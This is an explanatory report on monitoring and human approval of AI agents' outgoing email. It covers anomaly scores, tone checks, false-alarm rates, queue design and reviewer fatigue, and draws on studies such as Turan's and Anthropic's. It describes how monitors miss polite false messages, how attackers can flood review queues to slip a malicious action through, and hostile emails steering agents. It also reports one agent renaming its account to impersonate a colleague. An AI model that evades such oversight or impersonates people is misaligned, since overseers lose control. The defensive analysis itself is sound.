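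Zhao and colleagues also tested a defense that screens incoming text and then checks each action before the agent carries it out. With one of the models, it stopped every attack. On a separate set of harmless tasks, it interrupted only nine of 899 actions. However, the researchers had written the rules with these attacks in mind, and most of the harmless actions did not touch the resources that the added rules protect. They say the results do not show general protection.

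Unlike a check on wording, this defense can hold an email because the agent is about to send private data to an unknown address, even if the text sounds reasonable. It would not stop an attacker who persuades a refund agent to promise an ordinary refund to an ordinary customer, since sending that email is the agent's job.

### How anomaly detection scores a message

Anomaly detection needs a baseline, a description of the agent's normal messages. Suppose the bicycle company takes the refund agent's last 1,000 emails to customers and measures five things about each. For each measure, it calculates the average and the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical email lies from the average. It keeps a separate baseline for emails to suppliers, because a normal email to a supplier would be unusual if sent to a customer.

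The table compares the baseline with two new drafts: the false refund promise and a long, rude answer to a complaint about a late delivery. All the figures are invented.

| Measure | Average | Standard deviation | False promise | Rude answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient: how unusual for this agent (0–100) | 40 | 10 | 42 | 40 |
| Topic: distance from past emails (0–1) | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
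| Volume: emails in the past hour | 50 | 10 | 52 | 50 |
| Length: words | 120 | 30 | 126 | 210 |
| Tone: politeness (0–100) | 80 | 5 | 81 | 60 |

The topic measure can use the same kind of cosine similarity that Chen and colleagues used to find past messages. The tone measure needs a model that scores politeness.

The next step is to express each difference in standard deviations. The rude answer is 90 words longer than average, and 90 / 30 = 3. Its topic is 2 standard deviations from average and its tone is 4 below, while the other two measures are exactly average. One common way to combine these is to square them, add them up and take the square root:

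√(0² + 2² + 0² + 3² + 4²) = √29 ≈ 5.4

The false promise is 0.2 standard deviations from average on each of the five measures, so its distance is √(5 × 0.2²), or about 0.4. This simple distance can count the same oddity twice when two measures tend to rise and fall together, which a variant called the Mahalanobis distance corrects for.

To interpret a distance of 5.4, the company has to compare it with the distances of past emails. If 950 of the 1,000 had distances below 3.3, then 3.3 is the 95th percentile, and the company might hold any email above it. That threshold would catch the rude answer, which is well above it, but miss the false promise, which is closer to the average than nearly all of the agent's genuine emails.

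A threshold at the 95th percentile holds about 5% of normal messages by design, or 100 of the example company's 2,000 a day. At the 99th percentile, it would hold about 20. The company can therefore choose how many drafts to hold, but the baseline can't show how many of them will be bad. To find that out, the company has to run messages it knows to be bad through the system.

Researchers have described similar methods for other kinds of messages. *An LLM Agent-based Framework for Whaling Countermeasures* (2026) describes a method for fraudulent email aimed at senior people, which builds a profile of a person's role, authority and yearly work cycle, then scores incoming email for departures from it. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes a system that looks for sudden changes in a social media account's writing style, which may mean that somebody has sold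 or automated the account. A sudden change in the style of a company's own agent may only mean that the vendor has updated the model, in which case the company would need a new baseline.

An agent that deals with the public constantly writes to new people, so checking for unusual recipients can cause many false alarms. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, tested a flag that combined an agent's actions before sending with information about the recipient. It wrongly flagged 58 of 129 legitimate business emails to outsiders, or 45%. Leong also calculated that if 1% of cases were attacks, at most 3.85% of the alarms from a flag that used only the agent's actions would be real attacks. The tested flag was meant to catch one kind of attack, so other designs may do better, but a company should measure false alarms on its own external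 mail before relying on one.

### Why a polite, false message passes a tone check

A tone check scores how a draft sounds, for example how polite, angry or formal it is. Suppose the bicycle company's agent writes "We are happy to confirm your $900 refund" to two customers, one of whom returned the bicycle after ten days and the other after 60. The sentence is true only for the first customer, but both drafts get the same tone score because their words are the same and only the order records differ.

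People who are unsure of a fact sometimes show it by hedging or writing awkwardly. Language models write fluent, courteous sentences whether or not the facts are right, so tone is a poor clue to accuracy. If tone and accuracy are unrelated, holding the 100 least polite of the day's 2,000 messages would catch an average of 0.5 of the 10 bad ones, the same as picking 100 at random.

The result could be worse than random, because bad news sounds colder than good news. A tone check will probably score "We cannot refund this purchase" lower than a cheerful promise to pay, so a strict check might hold the correct refusal and release the false promise.

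Checking tone is no better for catching leaks. *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (2026) gives the example of a friendly follow-up email to the technology chief of a possible competitor, with confidential financial projections attached. The email asked the recipient to keep them confidential. The monitoring system recommended blocking it because of the attachment and the recipient's job, and rewording the email would not have made it safe to send.

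Tone checks are still useful because a rude answer to a grieving customer is a bad message even if every fact in it is right. The Stanford clinicians were also less likely to use drafts that lacked empathy, so tone seems to matter to the people who send messages.

*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) comes closest to a working example of tone monitoring on an agent's email. It describes software for running an agent over weeks or months. Before an email goes out, the software rates it on several features, including professional tone. It multiplies each feature's importance by how badly the draft does on it, both on scales that go up to 5, then adds the results and divides by the highest possible total. For email, the software calls for changes at a score of 0.30 and rejection at 0.50.

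In Brady's example, the agent wants to send an outsider an email full of internal web addresses and technical details.

| Feature | Importance | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed passwords or keys | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Internal web addresses | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| Details of internal systems | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Unprofessional tone | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Unsuitable recipient | 4 | 3 | 12 |

The total is 64 out of 125, or 0.51, so the software rejects the email. If the agent had written the same thing politely, the email would get no tone points and would score 52 out of 125, or 0.42. It would then need changes but would not be rejected, even though it would disclose just as much.

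Adding up points can also let one very serious fault through. By the same arithmetic, an email whose only fault was exposing a password would score 25 / 125, or 0.20, and pass. Springdrift avoids this with separate rules that block passwords whatever the score, and with a fixed list of permitted recipients. Any company that uses a combined score needs similar rules for faults it can't accept.

Brady reports on one installation with one user and did not test how accurately the software judges email. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) proposes that a monitoring agent read the tone and intent of other agents' messages and learn their normal behavior, but it offers these components as illustrations. There appears to be no published test of how many bad messages a tone monitor catches in agents' outgoing mail, or how many good ones it holds, so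 companies that buy one are relying on the vendor's claims.

### How many flags are right

Even a quite accurate check can be wrong most of the times it flags a message. Suppose the example company's check catches 90% of bad messages and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. Of the day's 2,000 messages, 10 are bad and 1,990 are good.

- Bad messages flagged: 90% of 10 = 9
- Good messages flagged: 5% of 1,990 ≈ 99
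- Total held: about 108
- Share of flags that are right: 9 / 108, or about 1 in 12

The check is useful even though it handles only about 95% of the messages correctly, compared with the 99.5% the company would get by releasing everything. A person who reads the 108 held drafts could stop nine bad messages, whereas 108 drafts chosen at random would contain about 0.5 on average. But the person will also have to read 11 acceptable drafts for every bad one.

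The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common bad messages are and how often the check flags good ones. The next table is for a hypothetical check that catches 90% of bad messages.

| Bad messages | Good messages wrongly flagged | Drafts held per day | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 108 | 1 in 12 |
| 0.5% | 1% | 29 | 1 in 3 |
| 0.5% | 0.1% | 11 | 4 in 5 |
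| 0.01% | 5% | 100 | 1 in 560 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 2 | 1 in 12 |

At these base rates, reducing false alarms raises the share of flags that are right far more than catching the last few bad messages does. If the check in the first row caught all 10 bad messages instead of nine, about 1 flag in 11 would be right. But to reduce false alarms and move down the table, a company usually raises the threshold for flagging a message, which also lets more bad messages through.

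Banks and brokerage firms have long scanned their employees' messages for misconduct, with results close to those in the last row. According to FinTech Global's *AI supervision* (2026), often less than 0.01% of corporate messages involve misconduct. One large institution scans about 5.5 million messages a day and raises an alert on 0.1% of them, or roughly 5,500, according to A-Team Insight. Firms interviewed for the same research told A-Team Insight that more than 90% of their alerts were false. RegTech Analyst's *Why legacy surveillance tools are failing compliance teams* reports that the research covered 16 firms and that the share of false alerts reached 99% at some of them.

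The industry calls this figure, the share of alerts that are wrong, the false-positive rate. Readers can easily mistake it for the share of good messages that raise an alert. If only 0.1% of all messages raise an alert, nearly every good message passes without one, but the scanner's users still spend most of their time on false alarms. A vendor that advertises a false-positive rate should say which of the two it means.

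Vendors paid for much of this evidence, and they benefit if older tools appear to work badly. Saifr, which sells compliance software, paid for the research on the 16 firms. Another vendor, Shield, commissioned the survey of banks covered in CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Is Cutting Financial Risk Management Costs* (2026). Banks in that survey still rated false alarms as their top problem, with no meaningful improvement since 2024.

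An older, undated survey from Informa Connect found that banks in Europe, the Middle East and Africa sent their regulators one report for every 12,000 alerts. Some of the other 11,999 may have been valid, because a bank can deal with a minor breach itself. The count also includes alerts about trades as well as messages. These systems monitor people, whose misconduct differs from an agent's mistakes. An agent has no motive to hide insider trading, but it might tell 50 customers the same wrong price.

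None of these figures measures how many bad messages the scanners miss. Banks identify false alerts by reviewing them, but nobody routinely reads the 99.9% of messages that raise no alert. In 1LoD's *The 2026 Surveillance Benchmarking Survey & Report* (2026), 93% of banks were confident that their surveillance could detect future market abuse, which is hard to justify from alerts alone. A bank could check for missed messages by reading a random sample, but this would be slow. If one message in 10,000 is bad and the scanner catches none of them, the bank would have to read about 30,000 messages that raised no alert to have a 95% chance of finding a bad one. It would have to read more if the scanner caught some.

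## How an approval queue works, and when more review makes it worse

The example company's automated check holds about 108 of the day's 2,000 drafts. Nine of those held are bad, and a person has to find them. How many the reviewer finds depends on their care and knowledge, but also on how the company has set up the queue and how many drafts it sends there.

### Which drafts to hold

The rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* would hold every email. Reid and colleagues suggest letting automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and keeping human review for those that are high-impact, irreversible, external, novel or low-confidence. Their approach would still hold every customer email if the company took "external" literally. Considering the recipient, reversibility and novelty together works better, as in this table for the bicycle company.

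| Draft | Recipient | Can the company undo it? | New for this agent? | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that a meeting has moved | Staff | Yes, with a correction | No | Goes out |
| Delivery date from the order system | Customer | Mostly | No | Goes out if it matches the system |
| Promise of a $900 refund | Customer | No | No | Waits for a refunds supervisor |
| Answer to a journalist | Outsider | No | Yes | Waits for the press office |
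| Monthly sales-tax return | Tax office | Not reliably | No | Waits for the accountant |

The held drafts go to different reviewers, since a press officer may not know the 30-day return rule.

A company can shorten the queue with standing approvals, in which a reviewer approves a type of message once and later messages of that type go out unreviewed. AWS accepts these for routine operations if they are narrow and revocable. An approval for sending delivery dates from the order system to the address on the order is probably narrow enough. AWS advises against wildcard approvals, such as one for all replies to customers, because they remove human oversight from a whole class of actions. A reviewer also grants a standing approval based on conditions at the time, so the company should reconsider it when the vendor updates the agent's model.

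### What the reviewer sees and approves

A reviewer judging the bicycle refund needs to see the email, the purchase date, the 30-day rule and the reason the check held the draft. AWS recommends storing this context and the agent's reasoning before notifying the reviewer, and highlighting the key facts so the reviewer doesn't have to search raw logs. The reviewer should probably see the records first and the agent's reasoning last, because an agent that wrongly grants a refund can usually give a plausible reason for it.

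Each approval should cover one exact text and one exact address, not just a display name. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner a question over the company chat. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague but addressed it to Alex, and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. A reviewer who saw that the message was addressed to Alex, but not which account would receive it, might well have approved it.

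An organization can enforce an exact approval with a digital fingerprint, a short code that software computes from the address, subject, text and attachments when the reviewer approves them. The mail system computes the code again just before sending and blocks the message if the codes differ, as they would if even one digit of the refund had changed.

A reviewer's edits need checking too. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a design for enforcing rules on agents while they run, sends any action a person has modified back through the automated checks. A supervisor who meant to reduce a refund from $900 to $90 but typed $9,000 would get a warning.

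### When nobody responds

Each held draft needs an expiry time, after which the system blocks it. If the system sent expired drafts instead, messages would go out unreviewed just when reviewers were busiest. In Besanson's worked example, an agent's purchase orders of €50,000 or more wait up to ten minutes for a manager, and the system refuses them if nobody decides. AWS suggests trying a second reviewer or a manager before blocking a draft.

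Expiry also stops drafts that have become false since the agent wrote them. For example, "Your bicycle will arrive tomorrow" is wrong if somebody approves it a day late.

Blocking also causes problems, however. A customer who hears nothing may dispute the card payment, and a tax return that expires in the queue will be filed late. For messages with a deadline, the system should alert somebody while there is still time to write the message by hand.

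### Who reviews, and what the log records

The reviewer should not gain from approving. A salesperson on commission, for example, has a reason to approve an optimistic delivery promise. FINRA's rules on who may supervise whom address a similar conflict at brokerage firms. Speed targets can create the same problem less visibly. If a company rates reviewers on approvals per hour, every rejection they have to explain lowers their rating.

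Reviewers also need to be able to do more than reject drafts. Reid and colleagues propose letting them stop an agent, pause a workflow or revoke access to a tool. If an agent starts quoting last year's prices, a reviewer who can only reject drafts will have to catch the mistake in each one, and may well miss it once or twice.

The log should include the approved message's fingerprint so that the company can later prove which text the reviewer accepted. On AWS's workflow service, the workflow history may not include the reviewer's name, because reviewers enter their decisions in a separate application that reports them on the reviewers' behalf. AWS therefore advises companies to keep that application's log as well.

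### What current products provide

Agent products generally supply a way to pause an action and leave much of the queue's design to the company.

| Product | What happens before an action | Who normally decides |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent from 2025 | The agent asks before actions with real-world consequences; on sensitive sites such as email, the user must watch it work | The user |
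| Amazon Bedrock Agents, user confirmation | The application shows the proposed function and its values for a yes or no | The application's user |
| Amazon Bedrock Agents, return of control | The agent hands the action to the application, which can check, change or reject it | Whoever the company chooses |
| AWS Step Functions | The workflow pauses until an approval application reports a decision | A separate reviewer |
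| LangChain, a toolkit for building agents | A person approves, edits or rejects each action that the developer has marked for review | Whoever the company chooses |

A person can watch the agent send one email, but nobody can watch it send 2,000. User confirmation is a reasonable check on the agent's mistakes, but the only reviewer is the person who wanted the email sent. Return of control lets a company add a fingerprint, an expiry time and a second reviewer, but the company has to build them itself.

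What a yes-or-no screen shows depends on how the developer has defined the function. If the function takes an address and a text, the user sees both, but if it takes only a case number and writes the email afterwards, the user sees only the case number and approves the email before it is written.

### How many drafts one reviewer can handle

Reading all 2,000 drafts at three minutes each would take 100 hours, or a full eight-hour day for 12.5 people. Reading only the 108 held drafts takes 5.4 hours, which one person can do in a day.

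Drafts still have to wait, because some arrive while the reviewer is reading another. Besanson applies a standard formula from queueing theory to such queues. With one reviewer, it becomes:

average wait = ρ / (μ − λ)

λ is the number of drafts that arrive per minute, μ is the number the reviewer can handle per minute, and ρ = λ / μ is the share of the day the reviewer is busy. With 108 drafts in 480 minutes, λ is 0.225. At three minutes per draft, μ is 0.333 and ρ is 0.675, so the average wait is ρ / (μ − λ) = 0.675 / 0.108, or about 6 minutes.

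| Drafts held per day | Reading time | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|
| 108 | 5.4 hours | 6 minutes |
| 130 | 6.5 hours | 13 minutes |
| 150 | 7.5 hours | 45 minutes |
| 155 | 7.75 hours | 93 minutes |
| 160 | 8 hours | No limit; the backlog keeps growing |

As more drafts are held for review, the wait rises slowly at first and then very fast. At 108 drafts a day, about one in 1,000 would wait more than an hour, but at 150 more than a quarter would. The automated check would only have to wrongly flag 7% of good messages instead of 5% to hold about 150 drafts a day.

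The formula assumes that drafts arrive at random, that review times vary a good deal around three minutes, and that unfinished drafts stay in the queue until the next working day. If every review took exactly three minutes, the waits would be half as long. If customers all wrote on Monday morning, the waits would be longer. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which proposes a fixed cap on reviewers' load, uses a simpler rule for an existing backlog. The expected wait is the backlog divided by the rate at which reviewers clear it. If 60 drafts are waiting and the reviewer handles 20 an hour, a new draft will wait three hours.

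A second reviewer would cut the average wait at 150 drafts from 45 minutes to less than one minute. That seems a large return on one salary, but each reviewer would be idle for more than half the day. If a company staffs the queue so that reviewers are always busy, drafts will wait a long time. Besanson concludes that whoever sets the rule for holding drafts should first know how many people will review them.

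### How many bad messages still go out

Suppose the reviewer catches a share r of the nine bad drafts in the queue. The automated check has already missed one, so the number of bad messages that go out each day is:

10 − 9r

With a perfect reviewer, one bad message a day still goes out, and with one who catches half, 5.5 do. If the reviewer approves everything, all 10 go out, and the company has paid for a check and a reviewer without becoming any safer.

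If r is 0.5, improving the reviewer helps more than improving the check. Raising r to 0.6 would stop another 0.9 bad messages a day, while a perfect check that put all 10 in the queue would stop only another 0.5.

If the company has people read all 2,000 drafts, the number becomes 10 − 10r. Reading everything is slightly better if r stays the same, but worse if the extra load reduces r by more than a tenth, for example from 80% to below 72%. That is a small margin for reviewers who would be reading nearly 1,900 more drafts for a chance to catch one more bad message.

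### A model of a tiring reviewer

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) modeled how a heavier load could reduce r by that much. The test used 125 actions that coding agents might take, such as deleting files or deploying software, but no messages to customers. Turan labeled 42 as safe and the other 83 as dangerous, meaning they needed approval or should not run at all. Software gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100 and sent those that scored at or above a threshold to a simulated reviewer.

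The reviewer's chance of stopping a dangerous action depends on ℓ, the number of actions reviewed so far:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

The reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first C reviews, where C is the reviewer's capacity. Each further review lowers the catch rate by two percentage points, down to a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer has a 60% chance of stopping a dangerous action at the 45th review and a 20% chance from the 65th onward.

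Dangerous actions can get through because the software releases them or because a tired reviewer approves them. Lowering the threshold for escalating actions to the reviewer reduces the first kind of miss and increases the second. Turan tried different thresholds and found that escalating everything was never the best option.

| Reviewer's capacity (C) | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Dangerous actions let through when everything is escalated |
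|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, the best threshold sent 80 of the 125 actions to the reviewer and let through about 35 of the 83 dangerous ones. Sending all 125 let through about 47 dangerous actions.

Turan openly assumed the decline in the reviewer's reliability and did not measure it in people. The percentages are also a poor guide to email, because Turan chose hard cases, two thirds of which were dangerous, compared with one in 200 of the example company's drafts.

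The advice depends heavily on what is assumed about the reviewer. In another part of the study, Turan treated the reviewer as perfect and counted releasing an action that should never run as 50 times as bad as asking a needless question. Under those assumptions, the best policy was to escalate almost everything. A company that assumes its reviewers never tire will tend to send them too much to review.

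### What the result depends on

In Turan's model, more review can do harm only because the catch rate falls as the reviewer's load grows. If the reviewer were as reliable on the last draft as on the first, each additional bad draft sent to review would be another one the reviewer might stop, and the only downside would be the extra time.

The fall also has to be steep. The next table applies Turan's formula, with a capacity of 25, to the example company. It assumes the bad drafts are spread evenly through the queue.

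| Arrangement | Drafts per reviewer | Average catch rate | Bad messages sent per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person reads the 108 held drafts | 108 | 53% | 5.2 |
| Four people share the 108 held drafts | 27 | Over 99% | 1.0 |
| Thirteen people share all 2,000 drafts | 154 | 43% | 5.7 |
| Eighty people share all 2,000 drafts | 25 | 100% | 0 |

Thirteen people reading everything would do slightly worse than one person reading only the held drafts. But if the floor were 70% instead of 20%, the thirteen would do slightly better, letting through 2.4 bad messages a day compared with the one person's 2.9.

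Nobody knows which accuracy floor is realistic for people reviewing email. Turan took the idea of a tiring reviewer from *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026). That paper gives three example accuracy curves, with floors of 50%, 60% and 70%. In one of them, accuracy starts at 90%, climbs to 100% as the person warms up, and then falls toward 70%. The curves draw on psychological research into fatigue, but the people in the study were simulated, and their task was to classify images. If reviewers do need to warm up, an almost empty queue would also make them less accurate.

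The number of reviewers matters as much as the curve. In the table, four people sharing the held drafts let through about a fifth as many bad messages as one person reviewing them alone. Turan's result is about one reviewer whose load grows, so it does not show that a company with enough reviewers would do harm by reviewing more messages.

More review makes things worse only if the screening before the queue is also better than chance. If the screening picked drafts at random, the extra drafts would be as likely to be bad as those already in the queue, and even a reviewer who caught only 20% of bad drafts would stop some by reading the extra ones.

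Another assumption is that the reviewer reads drafts in the order they arrive. In Turan's formula, only the drafts reviewed earlier reduce the catch rate, so adding low-risk drafts would do no harm if they always came after the riskiest ones. But the reviewer often has few drafts to reorder, because at 108 drafts a day an average of only 1.4 are waiting. If the recipients can wait, a company could leave low-risk drafts until late in the day, so that a tired reviewer's mistakes do less damage.

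Rest could also change the result. Neither Turan nor Zhang and colleagues let the reviewer recover during a session. A break that fully restored Turan's reviewer after every 25 drafts would remove the effect.

A busy reviewer might check less even when fully rested. *Queue & AI* (2026) models an experienced reviewer who glances at each AI draft, estimates its risk and decides whether to check it properly. Checking a draft delays everything behind it, so as the queue gets longer, the reviewer checks only the drafts that look riskiest. This would be bad for the bicycle company, because a polite refund promise doesn't look risky at a glance. Breaks would not help such a reviewer and might make things worse, since the queue would grow in the meantime.

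### Filling the queue on purpose

If reviewers become less careful under load, an attacker can overload them deliberately. Turan simulated this by placing one malicious action after a run of harmless ones, with a reviewer capacity of 25. Under a cautious policy that escalated 88% of routine actions, the malicious action got through 40% of the time after only 50 harmless ones. Under a policy that escalated 26%, it never got through until the attacker had sent about 100 harmless actions. By about 250, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time under both policies.

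This is a realistic worry for an agent with a public email address. A fraudster could send the bicycle company dozens of ordinary questions about late refunds before sending the fraudulent one, and each question would give the reviewer another draft to check.

*Flow-by-Flow* proposes giving each verified sender an allowance and routing extra submissions through a path that costs the sender more. A shop could similarly limit how many drafts one customer account can put in the queue each day. A fraudster could get around that limit by opening 50 accounts, so the shop would also have to verify identities. *Flow-by-Flow* points out that a second queue can form at that step.

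### Why equally accurate agents can need different amounts of review

An agent that can tell when it is likely to be wrong saves its reviewers a lot of reading. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Scale AI, tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patients' records. One question was whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system also stated how confident it was. The researchers accepted answers above a confidence threshold and counted the rest as going to a human reviewer. They chose the thresholds using half the cases and tested them on the other half.

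GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time on its own, and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. Humans had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers and 29.6% of Sonnet 5's for the system and reviewer together to be reliably right in at least 76% of cases.

The difference came from how well each model's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. A randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 68% of the time for Sonnet 5 and 60% of the time for GPT-5.4. Confidence unrelated to correctness would give 50%. As a result, about 84% of the Sonnet 5 answers that skipped review were right, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4.

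No human reviewed the answers in this study. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of cases right, then repeated the calculation with other values.

| Assumed success of human review | Review needed, GPT-5.4 | Review needed, Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68.8% | 41.6% |
| 85% | 49.9% | 29.6% |
| 90% | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| 95% | 29.3% | 25.6% |
| 100% | 27.2% | 25.6% |

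The two systems need almost the same amount of review when reviewers are perfect, but the amounts differ by 27 percentage points when reviewers are weak. The table also suggests how a queue could keep growing if Turan is right about fatigue. A company using GPT-5.4 might at first send 39% of its cases to reviewers who get 90% right. If that load tired them until they got only 80% right, the company would need to send them 69%, which would tire them further.

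The exact percentages are noisy because some systems state only a few different confidence levels, so a small change in the target can add many cases to the queue at once. At the 76% target, Qwen 3.7 Plus needed nearly twice as much review as the equally accurate MiniMax M3, even though Qwen's confidence was the better guide to its errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five levels and had to send every case to a human.

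The 76% target is also far below what a company would want for its email, and reviewers' own errors limit how high accuracy can go. If reviewers get 90% of cases right, sending them every case produces 90% accuracy. This limit matters a lot for outbound messages because 99.5% of the example company's messages are already good before review. If reviewers read all 2,000 and wrongly changed even 1% of the good drafts, they could introduce more errors than they removed.

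For email, an agent's stated confidence is best used only as an extra reason to hold a draft. For example, a person should review a draft if the agent reports low confidence in a refund amount. But a draft that another rule would hold should stay held however confident the agent says it is, because the agent may have read a hostile email telling it to be confident.

### When there are more drafts than reviewers can read

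Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer, by risk level and time period. If the queue exceeds it, the company slows the agents down, pauses the less important ones or adds reviewers. Slowing agents down may make them less useful, but otherwise reviewers have to work faster, and nobody will notice when they start approving messages without reading them.

A company with several agents also needs one queue, or at least one count of all the drafts awaiting review. Thirty drafts a day may look modest to the team that runs one agent, but five such agents sending drafts to the same reviewer produce the 45-minute wait. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies agents that share one person and proposes a penalty for each question based on how much attention it uses. In its model, agents then search longer for missing information when the person is busy and ask less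 often. For example, an agent that lacks an order number would look it up before interrupting anybody. The model assumes that every successful search returns a correct answer, which is optimistic for a company with expired documents in its files.

Reid and colleagues list several signs of an overloaded queue, including how long drafts have been waiting, how long reviewers spend on each, and how many planted errors they catch. They also suggest that a company measure how much the load itself reduces what reviewers catch, by giving them old cases with plenty of time and comparing the results with those under their normal load.

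The example company could also use planted errors to measure the curve that Turan assumed. It could plant two errors each morning and two each afternoon, and block those messages from being sent even if the reviewer approves them. After 40 working days it would have 80 results for each half of the day, roughly enough to distinguish a catch rate of 80% in the morning from one of 60% in the afternoon.

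## Experiments on whether reviewers catch bad items

Turan's simulated reviewer caught every dangerous action at first, and its catch rate never fell below 20%. Real people did worse in an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026. Each of 1,053 testers saw one dangerous command from an AI agent, and only 13.6% refused it. Because the experiment used computer commands, it is uncertain how far the figure applies to email. Experiments on AI-written text, long monitoring sessions and rare targets help reduce that uncertainty. Some researchers have also tested ways to make reviewers more careful.

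### One dangerous command each

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally asked users for permission before it ran a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of whether an automated classifier could make that decision instead. A research vendor hired professional testers to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command.

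The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (14%), and the classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two stopped a command, and the remaining numbers can be found by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

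If the classifier blocks commands by itself and a person reviews only what it lets through, the person adds very little. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, or about 5%. In many approval queues, however, software holds a draft and a person decides whether to release it. If those people judged as the testers did, only the 137 commands that both the testers and the classifier stopped would stay blocked, and people would release most of what the classifier had blocked. But a reviewer who knows that software has held a draft has a reason to look harder, and the testers had no such warning.

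The example company's automated check puts nine of the day's 10 bad messages in the queue. A reviewer who caught 13.6% of those nine would stop about one, so nearly nine of the 10 would still go out.

Testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. A person who reads 108 drafts a day would pass the 50th before the day was half over. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, because testers who click quickly get through more prompts, and some of them may have been careless from the start. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when each tester saw the dangerous command, or how many testers each percentage is based on.

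Anthropic also does not report the rate of false alarms, meaning how many harmless commands the classifier or the testers stopped in this experiment. This matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands and been useless. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the figures to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The classifier's score depends on the test. On a set of hostile actions devised by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, it missed 12% at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

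### How an email differs from a command

Anyone who reads and understands a command that deletes a database can see that it is dangerous. A false refund promise can read exactly like a valid one, so email reviewers could do even worse on invented facts than the testers did. They should do better on obvious disclosures, such as the chief executive's bank balances in Slack.

The testers probably did worse in this setting than dedicated reviewers would. A permission prompt interrupts someone who is trying to finish other work, and approving it is the fastest way to get back to that work, whereas a person who staffs an approval queue has no other task waiting. The testers also had no code of their own at risk, and nobody would have blamed them for a bad approval. A refunds supervisor whose name goes into the log has more to lose, at least if the company reads the log.

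Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment can't show whether one tester in seven reads every prompt and the rest read none, or whether every tester reads about one prompt in seven. A company should look for better reviewers in the first case and change the job in the second. It would need to test each reviewer many times to find out which case applies.

### Checking AI suggestions and AI-written replies

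*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to office work. The researchers showed 2,784 people tables from company reports, each with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI." (Scope 3 covers indirect greenhouse gas emissions, such as those from business travel.) Participants had to decide whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the statements themselves, so they knew which ones were wrong.

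People caught some kinds of error much more often than others. They caught 82% of wrong or misspelled numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong row or year, but only 31% of errors that broke one of the task's definitions, even though the definitions were at the bottom of every screen. Putting the 30-day return rule next to a refund draft may therefore not be enough if the reviewer has to work out how the rule applies.

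The first two percentages are much higher than Anthropic's 13.6%. The evidence was on the same screen as the suggestion, checking was the whole task, and four of the seven suggestions that counted toward the results were wrong. An email reviewer can have the first two advantages, but almost never such a high share of wrong items.

The researchers also required half the participants to type the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the other half only had to mark it as incorrect. The extra typing led people to reject fewer suggestions, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. Overall accuracy was 68% with the typing and 66% without, and the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other factors. The extra misses still matter for outbound messages, where a miss can do much more harm than a false alarm. An approval screen that requires a corrected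 draft before it accepts a rejection will probably let more bad messages through. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the rejected ones.

Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% of participants made no clear difference. The bonus was only £0.75, although that was more than a third of the £1.95 basic payment, and participants may not have expected to win it. Attitudes toward AI mattered more. Among the participants who had answered a survey a week earlier, those who were skeptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct suggestions. The person who pushed for the company to use an AI agent may therefore be a poor choice to review its messages.

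Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so their experiment can't show whether the suggestions made people worse. *Content-Driven Local Response* (Zindulka, Lehmann and colleagues, 2025) included such a comparison, in a study where 126 people each answered nine emails on their phones. They got a short briefing on what each reply had to say, for instance that they could not attend a school reunion on a certain date. The AI never saw the briefings, so only the person could put those facts into the reply.

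| How people wrote the reply | Replies that missed a key point of the briefing |
|---|---|
| By hand | 13% |
| With an AI draft of the whole reply | 18% |
| By tapping sentences in the incoming email and choosing suggested answers | 23% |

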